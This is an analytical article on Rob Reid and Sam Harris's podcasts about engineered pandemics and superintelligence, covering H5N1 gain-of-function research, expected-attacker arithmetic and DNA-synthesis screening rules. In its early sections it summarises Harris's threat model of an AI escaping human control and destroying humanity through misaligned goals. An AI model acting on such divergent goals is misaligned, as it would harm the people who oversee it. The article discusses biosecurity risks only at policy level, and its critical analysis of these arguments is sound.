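# Rob Reid and Sam Harris on Catastrophic Technologies and AI

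## The two speakers and their 2017 interview on bioterrorism and superintelligence

Rob Reid and Sam Harris are American podcasters who between 2017 and 2026 made or shared four long recordings about technologies that could kill on a vast scale. Much of their discussion is about synthetic biology (which Reid shortens to SynBio), the design and construction of genetic material and organisms. They fear that a person or a laboratory will make a pathogen and release it, on purpose or by mistake. They also discuss superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. Neither man works in virology or builds AI systems, and both base their arguments on other people's research.

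Reid's interest in the subject began with terrorism. He studied Arabic and geopolitics at Stanford and then went to Cairo as a Fulbright Fellow, according to the biography accompanying *Recipes for Future Plagues* (2022). There he researched Egypt's secular opposition and spent much time with Farag Foda, the country's most prominent secularist. Assassins killed Foda not long after Reid's year ended. Reid told Harris in 2021 that the murder and the years of terrorism that followed in Egypt left him with a lasting preoccupation.

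Reid later founded Listen.com, the company that created the Rhapsody music service, a forerunner of Spotify. After selling it, he divided his time between investing and writing. His second science-fiction novel, *After On* (2017), is an AI thriller with a subplot about a cult that has a man-made pathogen, which started his worry about engineered pandemics. He launched the After On podcast as a short companion to the book, to explore the science behind it, and the show continued after that. Reid now also runs Resilience Reserve, a venture fund, with Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference. The fund backs companies that make the world "more resilient in some important way", according to the episode page for *Privatizing the Apocalypse* (Harris, 2026). When Reid urges more spending on society's defences, he is urging something close to what he invests in, which listeners should know,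 although it is no argument against him.

Harris and Reid overlapped only briefly at Stanford because Harris dropped out for ten years. He came back to finish a philosophy degree, took a doctorate in neuroscience, and along the way wrote *The End of Faith*, a bestseller on religion and violence. Reid tells this story on the page for the 2017 interview, After On's *Sam Harris on Terrorism*, where he also mentions the years Harris spent in silent meditation. By the time of the interview, Harris had written for more than a decade about people who kill for an idea, and he had given a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, in June 2016.

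### The four recordings

- **12 September 2017, After On.** Reid questioned Harris for almost two hours. Harris re-released the interview, slightly edited, on his own podcast on 6 October. That podcast was then called Waking Up and has been Making Sense since 2018.
- **24 April 2021, Making Sense.** In *Engineering the Apocalypse*, a special of nearly four hours, Reid and Harris (2021) reversed the roles. Reid delivered a 100-minute monologue in four segments, and Harris questioned him in between.
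- **28 February 2022, both shows.** Reid questioned Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, about a virus-discovery programme of the US aid agency USAID. The version on Harris's feed, Making Sense's *Recipes for Future Plagues* (2022), lasts 118 minutes. Harris took no part in the questioning.
- **11 March 2026, Making Sense.** Harris questioned Reid again, this time about biosecurity, the same USAID programme and the role of AI in the development of bioweapons.

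Anyone can play the 2017 interview on Reid's site, and the 2021 special is on YouTube. Making Sense reserves its full-length episodes for subscribers, which presumably includes the 2026 conversation, but Reid also put the Esvelt interview on his own feed. In the notes to that After On episode, *Recipes for Future Plagues*, he explained that he and Harris wanted it out fast and that he already knew both Esvelt and the research. In June 2023, the two men also recorded a conversation about deepfakes with the head of a synthetic-audio company. Reid lists it on *The After On Podcast* at an hour and 52 minutes. It is about deception, so it is not part of the argument about mass death.

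### From bioterrorism to superintelligence

About half of the 2017 interview is Harris's life story. Much of the rest concerns nihilistic terrorism, whose perpetrators want destruction for its own sake, and AI comes up only late in the conversation. The technology site Ars Technica re-ran the interview in four parts in October 2018. The last part, *Rob Reid and Sam Harris, 4 of 4* (2018), opens with bioterrorism, moves on to what a super AI could do in certain worst cases, and closes with Reid and his co-host Tom Merritt discussing the interview and the novel. It runs 31 minutes, so it covers neither danger at length.

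Bioterrorism requires someone who wants to kill people, whereas the AI risk Harris describes requires no such intent from either people or machines. In his TED talk fifteen months earlier, Harris dismisses the army of malicious robots as a caricature. His concern is a machine so much more competent than its makers that a slight divergence between its goals and theirs could destroy them. He compares this to how people treat ants. People do not hate ants, and even step over them on the pavement, but they wipe out a colony without a qualm when they want to build on top of it. Preventing such a divergence is the aim of alignment, the researchers' term for the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend.

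Harris sets out three assumptions and challenges anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming to find fault with one of them:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains consist of ordinary atoms, and they manage to think flexibly across many domains.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines, because intelligence is the most valuable resource they have.
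3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, and probably stand nowhere near it.

It follows that people will sooner or later build machines more intelligent than themselves. In *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, Davey (2016) gives the same three assumptions as all one needs to accept.

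Harris's three assumptions are enough for superintelligence but not for catastrophe, and this part of his argument is easier to resist than it sounds from the stage. To get from a very intelligent machine to a disaster, he needs further premises, which he states more quickly. The first is that machines smarter than people will improve themselves, and that the process may run out of control, as the mathematician I. J. Good warned when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion". The second is that a small mismatch of goals will do enormous harm, and the third is that people will have only one chance to get the starting conditions right. Someone could accept all three of the original assumptions and still think that engineers will catch a mismatch in time and correct it. Harris's comparison with ants doesn't settle the matter, because AI developers design their systems and test them before release,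 and ants did neither with human beings. The dispute is about whether that advantage survives once the system is much cleverer than its testers.

The assumption that people will keep making progress also needs more scrutiny. Harris asks his audience what could stop progress for good, and his serious candidates are nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. He leaves out a decision to stop. He may be right that no such decision would hold, given how valuable greater intelligence is to whoever has it, but that is a political forecast and is less well established than the claim that brains are made of atoms.

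### "Better at what?"

Within months of the talk, *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, made the good objection that Harris treats intelligence as a single quality and a universal yardstick. He does draw it as a line, with a chicken low down, the audience further up, the mathematician John von Neumann above them, and a long empty stretch beyond. If there is no such line, it is unclear what it means for a machine to pass us on it. A machine might outdo everyone at some things for decades and remain hopeless at others, including whatever it would need to take control.

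Harris could reply with a second argument from the talk, which reaches the same conclusion without depending on the long line. He imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits, he says, run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so in one week the machine would do a million weeks of work. That is a little over 19,000 years, which Harris rounds to 20,000. By the same ratio, a company or country six months ahead of its rivals would be half a million years ahead.

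This answers part of the objection. The argument requires only machines that can do what a research team does, not minds far above von Neumann's. But the machine must be able to do *all* of what the team does, and the blog post questions that generality. The factor of a million is also shaky, because it compares the speed of components, and a machine may need many more steps than a brain for the same thought. Much research also consists of waiting for experiments, which faster thinking cannot speed up. Still, the argument doesn't need a factor that large. At a factor of a hundred, a year of the team's work would take less than four days.

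A more sweeping objection is that computers only run mathematical models, and that no such model could reproduce the intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2016. Harris's argument depends only on machines outperforming people at the tasks that confer power, whether or not they work the way an animal's brain does.

### How near, how likely and what to do

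Harris did not predict when superintelligence would arrive. He called his scenario terrifying and likely, and said he found it hard to see how progress in AI would not destroy us or lead us to destroy ourselves. He argued that the speed of progress does not matter, because any progress will eventually lead to superintelligence if it continues. He scorned researchers who reassured the public that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away, including one who had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely, so a distant arrival is reassuring only if the safety work is known to take less time. Borrowing an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Harris said that if an alien civilisation wrote to announce that it would land in 50 years, people would not simply count down the months.

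That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks nothing needs to be done because superintelligence is far off, but it is weaker as a claim that speed is irrelevant. Speed may not affect whether superintelligence arrives, but it affects how many mistakes people can make and learn from beforehand. Harris's own claim that there will be only one chance depends on the final stage of progress being fast.

He also thought that a perfectly obedient machine would be dangerous. It would end most physical and intellectual labour, and under present political arrangements, that could make a few people trillionaires and leave everyone else to starve. If Russia or China heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy such a machine, Harris said, the rumour alone could be enough to make the species "go berserk". He also cited competition in reply to those who expect machines to share human values because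 people will wire them into their own brains. He argued that developers in a race would do the easier thing first, and that building the machine alone is easier than building it and completing neuroscience too.

Harris admitted he had no solution. He wanted more people to think about the problem, and he wanted something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because it produced the first atomic bombs, and an arms race followed.

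Reid's own version of the danger was a fast one. In November 2017, two months after he interviewed Harris, he was a guest on a legal podcast. The host's notes, *Mass Bioterrorism, Runaway Artificial Intelligence, and Other Romps with Rob Reid* (Baker, 2017), list among the topics the possibility that an AI will take off and begin to act against humanity's interests within hours. On Harris's ratio that is not absurd, since one hour of machine time would equal about 114 years of human work. But Reid considered synthetic biology the greater threat. In 2021, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *The Existential Threat of Engineered Viruses and Lab Leaks*, he was asked what was most likely to cause humanity's self-destruction. He declined to look a century ahead and answered for the next 30 years, ranking synthetic biology above nuclear weapons and well above a super AI running amok, though he called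 that a real possibility.

This is a difference of emphasis more than a contradiction, since Harris refused to give a time frame and Reid's ranking holds only within the one he chose. Reid also worries about many people, some malevolent and some careless, while Harris in 2016 was worried about a few companies and governments racing each other. Reid later took a more playful interest in AI. In *An "Observatory" For a Shy Super AI?*, an 80-minute monologue from August 2024, Reid (2024) asked whether people might already share the world with a superintelligence that prefers to go unnoticed. Harris was still worried six years after his TED talk. When the host of The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!* asked him whether he was optimistic about humanity's chances of survival, he replied that he could not say he was.

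### How the interview led to the later work

Reid kept working on bioterrorism. In autumn 2018 he published a four-part essay on Medium. He then had a long conversation with Naval Ravikant, an entrepreneur and investor, which he posted in two parts in March 2019. That conversation led directly to an invitation to speak at TED's annual conference in April, with about eleven days' notice, as he recalled in the notes to After On's *About That TED Talk*.

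*How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity* (Reid, 2019), the official page for the talk, describes a world in which more and more people have the tools to make a doomsday pathogen. Reid begins with mass murderers who expect to die in the act, and asks what difference the weapon makes. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he compares the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, with ten knife attacks in China that together killed roughly as many people. He then discusses Andreas Lubitz, the airline pilot who killed himself and 149 others by flying his plane into the French Alps. The murderous intent is much the same in each case, and the toll depends on the means available to the killer. This point hardly needs statistics, though a dozen incidents in three countries prove little by themselves. Reid then asks what happens when people with that intent can use a technology that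 is advancing quickly and that most people rightly welcome.

The talk also covers harm done without malice, in what Reid called a ghost story, set in 2026, about a brilliant virologist who creates a terrible pathogen in the hope of understanding pandemics better. In an article that accompanied the talk's release in June, Reid (2019), in *Video exploring synthetic biology's power to help us or destroy us*, wrote that the advances behind such a story are neither evil nor saintly, just astoundingly powerful. The usual term is dual-use technology, which means technology or knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Reid has said that people would be fools to deny themselves what synthetic biology promises, against cancer for instance, and the notes to his TED episode list several of his interviews with the field's enthusiasts.

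Synthetic biology's potential for both good and harm makes the policy question hard, and its falling cost makes the question urgent. The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Synthetic Biology for Medicine and Murder*, another interview Reid gave after TED, describes the field as expensive for now but nearly affordable for hobbyists. A society has no way to monitor every hobbyist as closely as it can monitor a few expensive laboratories.

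Harris and Reid met again at the 2019 conference, and Harris proposed that they make something ambitious together. They made the April 2021 special, in which Reid called the spread of this power to private hands "privatizing the apocalypse".

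## The 2021 argument that the power to kill millions is spreading to individuals

Reid used "privatizing" to mean a change in who decides to run the risk. Nobody could gamble with the survival of civilisation before nuclear weapons, and during the Cold War only the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union could. Reid did not admire that arrangement, but the two leaders represented hundreds of millions of people and worked under some checks, and the world could afford to spend trillions of dollars on deterring them because there were only two. Reid argued that a scientist who decides to make a pathogen capable of killing millions takes a similar gamble without needing any outsider's permission.

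Reid's example was research on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. He cited a World Health Organization count of 630 cases and 375 deaths over a decade, a death rate of about 60%, although undiagnosed mild cases would lower the true rate. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and the other worked in Wisconsin. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The dispute over such research is about work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Reid acknowledged that the teams might have consulted an internal review board, but said that "no regulator, no judge" and no other outside body could have forbidden the work.

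That is wrong for the Dutch team. Fouchier and two colleagues described their approvals in a policy article, excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012). The Dutch environment ministry gave them an explicit permit in 2007, after an independent scientific committee advised it that the risk to people and the environment would be negligible under the conditions the team proposed. "Privatizing" is also an odd word for the two projects, since the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both.

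A narrower version of Reid's complaint still holds. One country's officials judged the risk, while people everywhere would have borne the consequences of an escape. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for 'dangerous' research* reports that the Dutch government later declined to create a separate advisory committee for dangerous research, which left scientists to assess the risks themselves.

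### What the flu researchers made, and why

Fouchier wanted to test his colleagues' assumptions about H5 flu, which he thought they accepted too readily. Some argued that the virus would never evolve to spread through the air between people because it never had. Others thought it would become less lethal if it did. "To me, that was weak," he said of the first argument (Medical Xpress, 2011). If these colleagues were wrong, health authorities would want to know before an outbreak. The EU's disease agency took a similar view in *Laboratory created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (ECDC, 2012), where it counted the studies as a contribution to assessing the risk from such viruses.

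A US advisory board on biosecurity at first recommended that the journals withhold details of the two teams' methods. Fouchier later complained, in Healthcare in Europe's *Investigating the HFN1 virus*, that because he could not explain the benefits, "the only thing left to discuss was risk". According to the Red Deer Advocate's *Controversial bird flu study ready to fly*, the board withdrew its objection in March 2012, after he corrected what he called misconceptions about how lethal his viruses were. The head of the NIH agreed to full publication and wrote that the information had "clear value" for public health preparedness. Both papers appeared that year, and Fouchier's reported that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died.

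Reid had not always been careful on this point. In his 2019 TED talk, according to the transcript on Amara, he said the researchers had left the virus "every bit as deadly" and made it "wildly contagious". His 2021 monologue opened with a pandemic that kills half the people it infects and shuts down the power supply, a scenario he said was based on the H5N1 work. But when Harris asked him about the research, he conceded that nobody knows what these viruses would do in people. He said they might be far worse than the ferret results suggest, or they might be "a dud", and that he used the episode partly as a metaphor.

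He also argued that the uncertainty no longer matters, because biologists' tools have improved so much that the 2011 work was only a rough prototype. He may be right about the tools, but the H5N1 research then shows only that well-meaning scientists will attempt such work, not that they produced a virus able to end civilisation.

### The case against gain-of-function research

Reid wants nobody to do this research. He argued first that nature may never produce what the laboratories produce. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would think differently if H5N1 were certain to become airborne within about five years through the same mutations the researchers had found. That would be like spotting an asteroid on its way to Earth. But many different sets of mutations might have the same effect, so the laboratory's version might not be the one people eventually face.

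This is a good point about the usefulness of the research. His claim that nature is unlikely to produce a highly contagious H5N1 is weaker. He said that none had evolved in many centuries, but scientists did not detect the lineage that infects people until the 1990s, and Fouchier called the same inference weak.

Reid next argued that laboratories of every security level leak. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a British laboratory, infected two people and killed one. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory in the highest biosafety class, then escaped again two weeks after work resumed. The H5N1 teams worked in laboratories one class lower, although Fouchier's was an enhanced version built for the purpose. Reid took no position on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, but he thought even a 1% chance that it did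 was a strong argument for a ban.

One could object that these escapes killed few people. The 1977 flu pandemic, which Reid didn't use, is a better precedent. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, cites it as a case of a laboratory-preserved organism spreading worldwide. Researchers still dispute whether an accident or a vaccine trial released the virus, but either way it came from a freezer, and its descendants circulated for about 30 years.

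Reid also worried about people who work in laboratories. In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores from a US Army biodefence laboratory to news organisations and senators, and five people died. The FBI's main suspect killed himself before any trial. Reid argued that biosafety rules mostly guard against accidents and so do little to stop an employee who wants to cause harm, and that every additional laboratory increases the number of people who might try.

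Reid combined these dangers in a rough calculation. The chance of an escape from one such project might be far below 1%, but a pandemic would do so much harm that the expected loss is still enormous. The calculation leaves out any lives the research might save, and he and Fouchier disagree mainly about that benefit. Fouchier thought that knowing what the virus could become would help people prepare for it, while Reid doubted that the knowledge would match what nature produced.

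The US government never settled the matter. It stopped funding such research in 2014, after officials mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It resumed funding in 2017 and renewed support for the two H5N1 projects in 2019. Reid stressed that the government had paused only its funding, and that private laboratories could carry on.

### Killers and their tools

Almost everyone doing this research means well, so Reid had to explain separately why anyone would start a pandemic on purpose. The attacker would probably die of the disease or have to live in the devastated society it left behind. Fear of retaliation, which restrained the Soviet Union, cannot deter someone who already intends to die.

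Reid argued that technology is the "force multiplier" when such people set out to kill as many as they can. He returned to two examples from his TED talk, the Chinese school attacks and the Germanwings pilot Andreas Lubitz, and compared them with the gunman who murdered 58 concertgoers in Las Vegas in 2017. The gunman killed more than twice as many people as the ten Chinese attackers combined, and Lubitz killed well over twice as many as the gunman. Each did about as much harm as his weapon allowed, Reid said, and nothing shows that any of them did as much as he wanted.

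There is no evidence for the opposite either. Lubitz may barely have thought about his passengers. Reid told Fridman that even Osama bin Laden would have recoiled from exterminating humanity, so the people who would kill everyone are probably a small fraction of mass murderers. But Reid's argument requires only a few such people, and they need not succeed, because killing even 0.1% of humanity would mean eight million deaths.

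The cases also show that killers need not understand how their weapons work. The Las Vegas gunman presumably knew little about ballistics, and Lubitz could not have designed an Airbus. Reid expects the same to become true of biology because he considers it an exponential technology. The cost of such a technology falls and its power rises by compounding steps, so non-experts can soon do what only experts could do before. The Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, took 13 years and about $3 billion to read one human genome. By 2021, reading one cost $300, a ten-millionth as much.

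That comparison overstates the trend, because the $3 billion paid for a whole research programme, not just one reading. Reading DNA, making DNA and making a working virus are also different tasks. Reid said in the TED talk that these are separate but closely related disciplines, all advancing fast.

Falling costs could let a murderer use a well-meaning researcher's work. A virus's genome is a small data file that thieves can copy without entering a laboratory. A brilliant scientist could design something terrible to study it, and a far less able person could use the stolen design 20 years later with much better tools. Reid found this delay especially dangerous because nobody today can judge what a published or stolen genome will make possible by then.

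### The two circles

Reid asked his listeners to picture two circles. The first, which is small and stable, contains the people who will snap this year and kill as many others as they can. The second contains everyone who could kill millions if they wanted to. It used to hold a few heads of state, but he thinks it is growing very fast. He said the circles will eventually overlap.

The second circle's size matters greatly because the expected number of attackers a year is the number of people able to attack times the yearly rate at which people become willing. Reid spoke of hundreds of suicidal mass killers a year worldwide. If there were 400 among 8 billion people, which are illustrative figures and not Reid's, the yearly rate would be one in 20 million. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, used a higher rate of one in a million for a similar calculation. The table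 gives results for both rates.

| People able to attack | Expected attackers a year, at one in 20 million | Time until an even chance of one attacker | The same, at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.000015 | about 46,000 years | about 2,300 years |
| 30,000 | 0.0015 | about 460 years | about 23 years |
| 10 million | 0.5 | about 17 months | about 25 days |

The first row is close to Reid's guess for 2021, which was that hundreds of virologists, but not thousands, could recreate a virus like smallpox. The second uses the number of people in an estimate by Kevin Esvelt that Reid later adopted. The third would require something like the future Reid imagined, in which schools own the necessary machines. Making Sense (2021) advertised the danger as "far higher and nearer-term than almost anyone realizes". At the lower rate, that is true of deliberate attacks only if the number of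 people able to carry them out soon reaches the millions.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, had already worked out a formal version. The median time to the first catastrophe is about 0.7 divided by the product of the two numbers. To estimate how many people might acquire the ability, he found that about 180,000 people had published five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years. He acknowledged that far fewer were engineering organisms. He also calculated that if the number of able people rises by 1% a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

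Sotos's model is more pessimistic than the two circles in one respect, because he assumes that the first attempt always ends civilisation. His yearly rate covers accidents and folly as well as malice, so it includes the careless laboratories that worry Reid. In the 2021 paper, Sotos called his rate of one in a million "probably too low".

The multiplication works only if able people are exactly as likely as everyone else to become murderous. That may not hold, since years of training may weed out unstable people. Reid said in the TED talk that the few who could make such a pathogen today "tend to be stable and successful", which left him only just comfortable. Fridman went further and told him that malevolent people are usually incompetent, because people who are very good at something tend to find fulfilment in it. Reid agreed, but replied that good people's superior numbers and skill do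 not stop mass shootings. Fort Hood, a base with 45,000 trained soldiers, has had two. Education does not screen out everyone either. The man who shot 12 people dead at a Batman premiere in Colorado had been a doctoral student in neuroscience.

Someone might also train *in order to* attack, in which case the circles are not independent. Sotos noted that a single person who did this successfully would reduce his model's estimate to zero years. Even if only one in 10,000 of the 400 willing killers acquired the skill each year, that would add 0.04 attackers a year, about 27 times the figure for 30,000 able people. However, most suicidal crises pass, as Reid pointed out in another context, and few would last as long as a degree in virology takes. An ideology can last that long, and a group that has one can recruit people who already have the skill.

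### Delusion, ideology and the lone attacker

Harris thought that some people, perhaps hundreds or thousands in every generation, will always be willing to kill millions. He concluded that changing minds cannot be enough and that society has to make the technology hard to acquire. Reid's remedies also aim to make it hard to acquire, but he rejected a ban on synthetic biology because the field has medical promise and other countries would ignore the ban.

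Harris also questioned whether the same people would be willing to use different weapons. In *The End of Faith*, he had contrasted a grandfather who bombed Dresden with one who killed a woman and her children with a shovel. The bomber killed more people, but most of us would find the other man much more disturbing. Making a pathogen would be even more abstract than dropping a bomb, since the attacker would never have to see anyone die and could not be sure what would happen. Harris imagined someone who wanted to make many people ill to prove a point and accepted a risk of killing millions. If he is right, a rate taken from shootings and stabbings underestimates how many people would be willing to use a biological weapon. His guess about psychology is plausible, but he offered no data for it.

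He then distinguished ideology from delusion. An ideology gives its followers a reason to kill that makes sense to them, and it usually takes a group to sustain, although the Unabomber sustained his alone. A deluded person needs no coherent reason, so there may be no doctrine to argue with or leader to deter.

This bore on whether groups or lone attackers are the greater danger, which Reid had not settled when the conversation began. Groups can pool money and expertise, and their members can be in several places at once. But lone attackers are far more common, and apart from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, he could think of no group committed to killing everyone. He added that groups get caught because members have to communicate, and some defect or boast. A lone gunman's preparations are often legal and leave almost nothing to detect. By the end he was "swinging toward being more concerned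 about lone wolves than groups". He and Harris discussed lone attackers again in 2026.

### How quickly skill spreads

Lone attackers are the hardest to catch but also the least likely to have all the necessary skills. Scholars who doubt forecasts like Reid's emphasise tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot get from written instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that this knowledge spreads slowly between people and laboratories, and that its absence hampered even well-funded state weapons programmes.

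Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. The cult had money, well over a thousand members and several biologists, and it wanted to bring about the end of the world. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. It turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Reid argues that the cult fell short because the necessary tools did not exist yet. That cannot be the full explanation, because the cult had failed with agents that governments had turned into weapons decades earlier.

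Harris replied that technology tends to embed its makers' knowledge, so that eventually people without that knowledge can use it. Reid added that the gene-editing tool CRISPR did not exist when the flu researchers did their work, and that high schools were teaching it ten years later. About a quarter of the teams he saw listed for an international student competition in synthetic biology came from high schools. Sotos expects specialised software to spread the ability further, even without superintelligence. AI as a source of skill became a main topic of the 2026 conversation.

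The reply is convincing about the direction of change but much less so about its speed. Reid's favourite comparison is the video call, which billions of people can now make without understanding computers. Companies spent fortunes making video calls easy because billions of customers wanted them, but no company has a reason to make every step of a biological attack easy. The danger comes from equipment that firms simplify for medicine and research. That equipment may make some steps of an attack easier and leave others as hard as before.

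Reid's own evidence is mixed too. David Evans, the Canadian virologist whose team recreated an extinct relative of smallpox in 2016, said the work took advanced scientific training, a specialised laboratory and a fair amount of inside knowledge. Reid was sure that all these requirements had eased by 2021, but he did not say by how much.

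## What laboratories, companies and governments should do, 2021 to 2023

Reid told Harris in 2021 that who is responsible for a technology's misuse depends on how fast the technology develops. Nobody blames the medieval Chinese smith who made the first firearm for today's mass shootings, he argued, because the danger took centuries to arrive and society had ample time to decide what to do about guns. Synthetic biology is developing too fast for that, so Reid thinks the people closest to it, who can best foresee its dangers, have a duty to imagine the worst uses of their work and prevent them.

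Reid's example of failure is the US Department of Health and Human Services, which in 2005 put the genome of the 1918 flu on the internet. That flu killed about 50 million people. The futurist Ray Kurzweil objected to the posting, and Reid said he could have warned the department that someone might turn the genome into a weapon within a couple of decades. Reid called the decision naive and considers it disastrous, but the government's biosecurity advisers had looked ahead, as he asks. They reviewed the research before it appeared and unanimously backed publication.

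A duty to foresee consequences therefore gives little protection on its own, especially when the people who have that duty want the research to go ahead. Although Reid generally favours free markets, he wanted the industry to regulate itself more than any other in history and governments to monitor it relentlessly.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Reid's first remedy concerns the companies that make DNA to order, which supply most laboratories with long strands. In DNA synthesis screening, these companies check who is ordering and whether the ordered sequence is dangerous. In 2021 many of them did this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare every order with a shared database of pathogen genomes.

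Reid says about 95% of orders show no meaningful overlap with a pathogen and are approved without further review. Specialists, often with doctorates, spend an hour or two on each of the others and usually find the overlap harmless. A few orders need several more hours, and the company may then approve them, amend them or report them to the FBI. Sarah Carter, a science policy expert, estimated that members spend almost $15 per order on these checks.

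Reid admired the system but thought it had many gaps. The government had not revised its 2010 guidance in ten years, and companies did not have to follow it. The guidance did not cover benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The consortium's members supposedly held 80% of the world's capacity, but Reid found that this figure was an old guess and nobody could remember who had made it. Only one member was Chinese. Screening was also taking a growing share of companies' margins as DNA became cheaper. A contact at Twist Bioscience, a large member company, told him that some firms were opting out to save money.

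The other 20% worried him most. Where he grew up, one shop reliably sold beer to teenagers and every teenager knew which, so it hardly mattered that the other shops obeyed the law. He wanted governments to hold every supplier and DNA printer to the same rules, and to ban anyone from making pandemic-grade DNA.

He did not expect this to stop every determined expert. He compared it to airport security, which cut American hijackings from about 40 a year to almost none without making them impossible. Most suicidal crises will pass before a person can overcome an obstacle that takes long planning, though such an obstacle will do less to stop a patient group.

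### The rules in late 2026

US policy has moved towards Reid's demands, though slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of "reactive steps" by government and industry since scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. The health department revised its guidance in 2023, and its advice to check sequences and customers now covers makers of benchtop machines too, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. In a framework issued in April 2024, the White House told researchers with federal life-sciences grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

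The replacement was issued on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. To sell to grant-holders, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. These details come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for binding rules.

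| What Reid wanted in 2021 | US policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding rules | Grant-holders who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years |
| Every supplier | Firms that sell only to private customers need not screen |
| DNA printers | New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Rules that keep pace with the industry | A review at least every four years |
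| Worldwide coverage | The policy applies only in the United States |

The second row concerns the same problem as Reid's beer shop example. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department regulate suppliers regardless of who their customers are. The House has a similar bill, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, but Congress has passed neither bill.

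*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relayed specialists' reactions, gathered by the journal *Science*, to new US rules on synthetic DNA. The bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that the standards agency, NIST, would get enough money for the verification. Kevin Esvelt, whom Reid interviewed in 2022, expected the rules to make misuse harder and hoped they would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules don't cover many benchtop machines already in use. She also called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

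Abroad, the European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also points to efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. That could work for companies that export, but suppliers with only domestic customers would have no such reason to change.

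Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even this target from within the field falls short of Reid's, since he thought 80% of capacity was nowhere near enough. But the three also propose that nobody should easily be able to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Reid's analogy lacks this condition, and its beer shop was a problem because every teenager knew about it.

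### The rest of the "global immune system"

Screening was the first of five components in what Reid called a global immune system. The second was early detection, using internet searches for symptoms, routine testing of patients, and samples of air and wastewater. The third was hardening society, for instance with germ-killing lamps in public places and better care for people in despair. The fourth was vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses, and the fifth was an emergency command with the president's full authority, backed by stockpiles of masks and places to quarantine. Reid argued that all this would cost at most 1% or 2% of what Covid-19 cost. One official estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $7.9 trillion. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the National Academy of Medicine, told Reid that a universal flu vaccine might cost up to $200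 million over ten years, with at least an even chance of success. Reid thought it would be worth trying even at $2 billion with a 1% chance of success. Flu costs the United States about $361 billion a year, so a 1% chance of ending it is worth about $3.6 billion in the first year alone.

That is a strong argument for cheap research, even if many projects fail. One of Reid's bets has since done badly. He hoped that BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine that costs as little as seven cents a dose, might protect people against Covid and other respiratory infections. Much of his evidence came from comparisons between places, such as the lower Covid death rate in eastern Germany, where more old people had received the vaccine. He said this might be coincidence and asked for proper trials. The BRACE trial, which reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023, randomly assigned nearly 4,000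 health workers to BCG or a placebo. Within six months an estimated 14.7% of the BCG group had fallen ill with Covid, against 12.3% of the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. The result removes the main reason for urgency, though it does not rule out a benefit against other infections. Reid also passed on a forecast that machines would print vaccines in pharmacies within three to five years, which was too optimistic.

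### Bans, safeguards and rogue states

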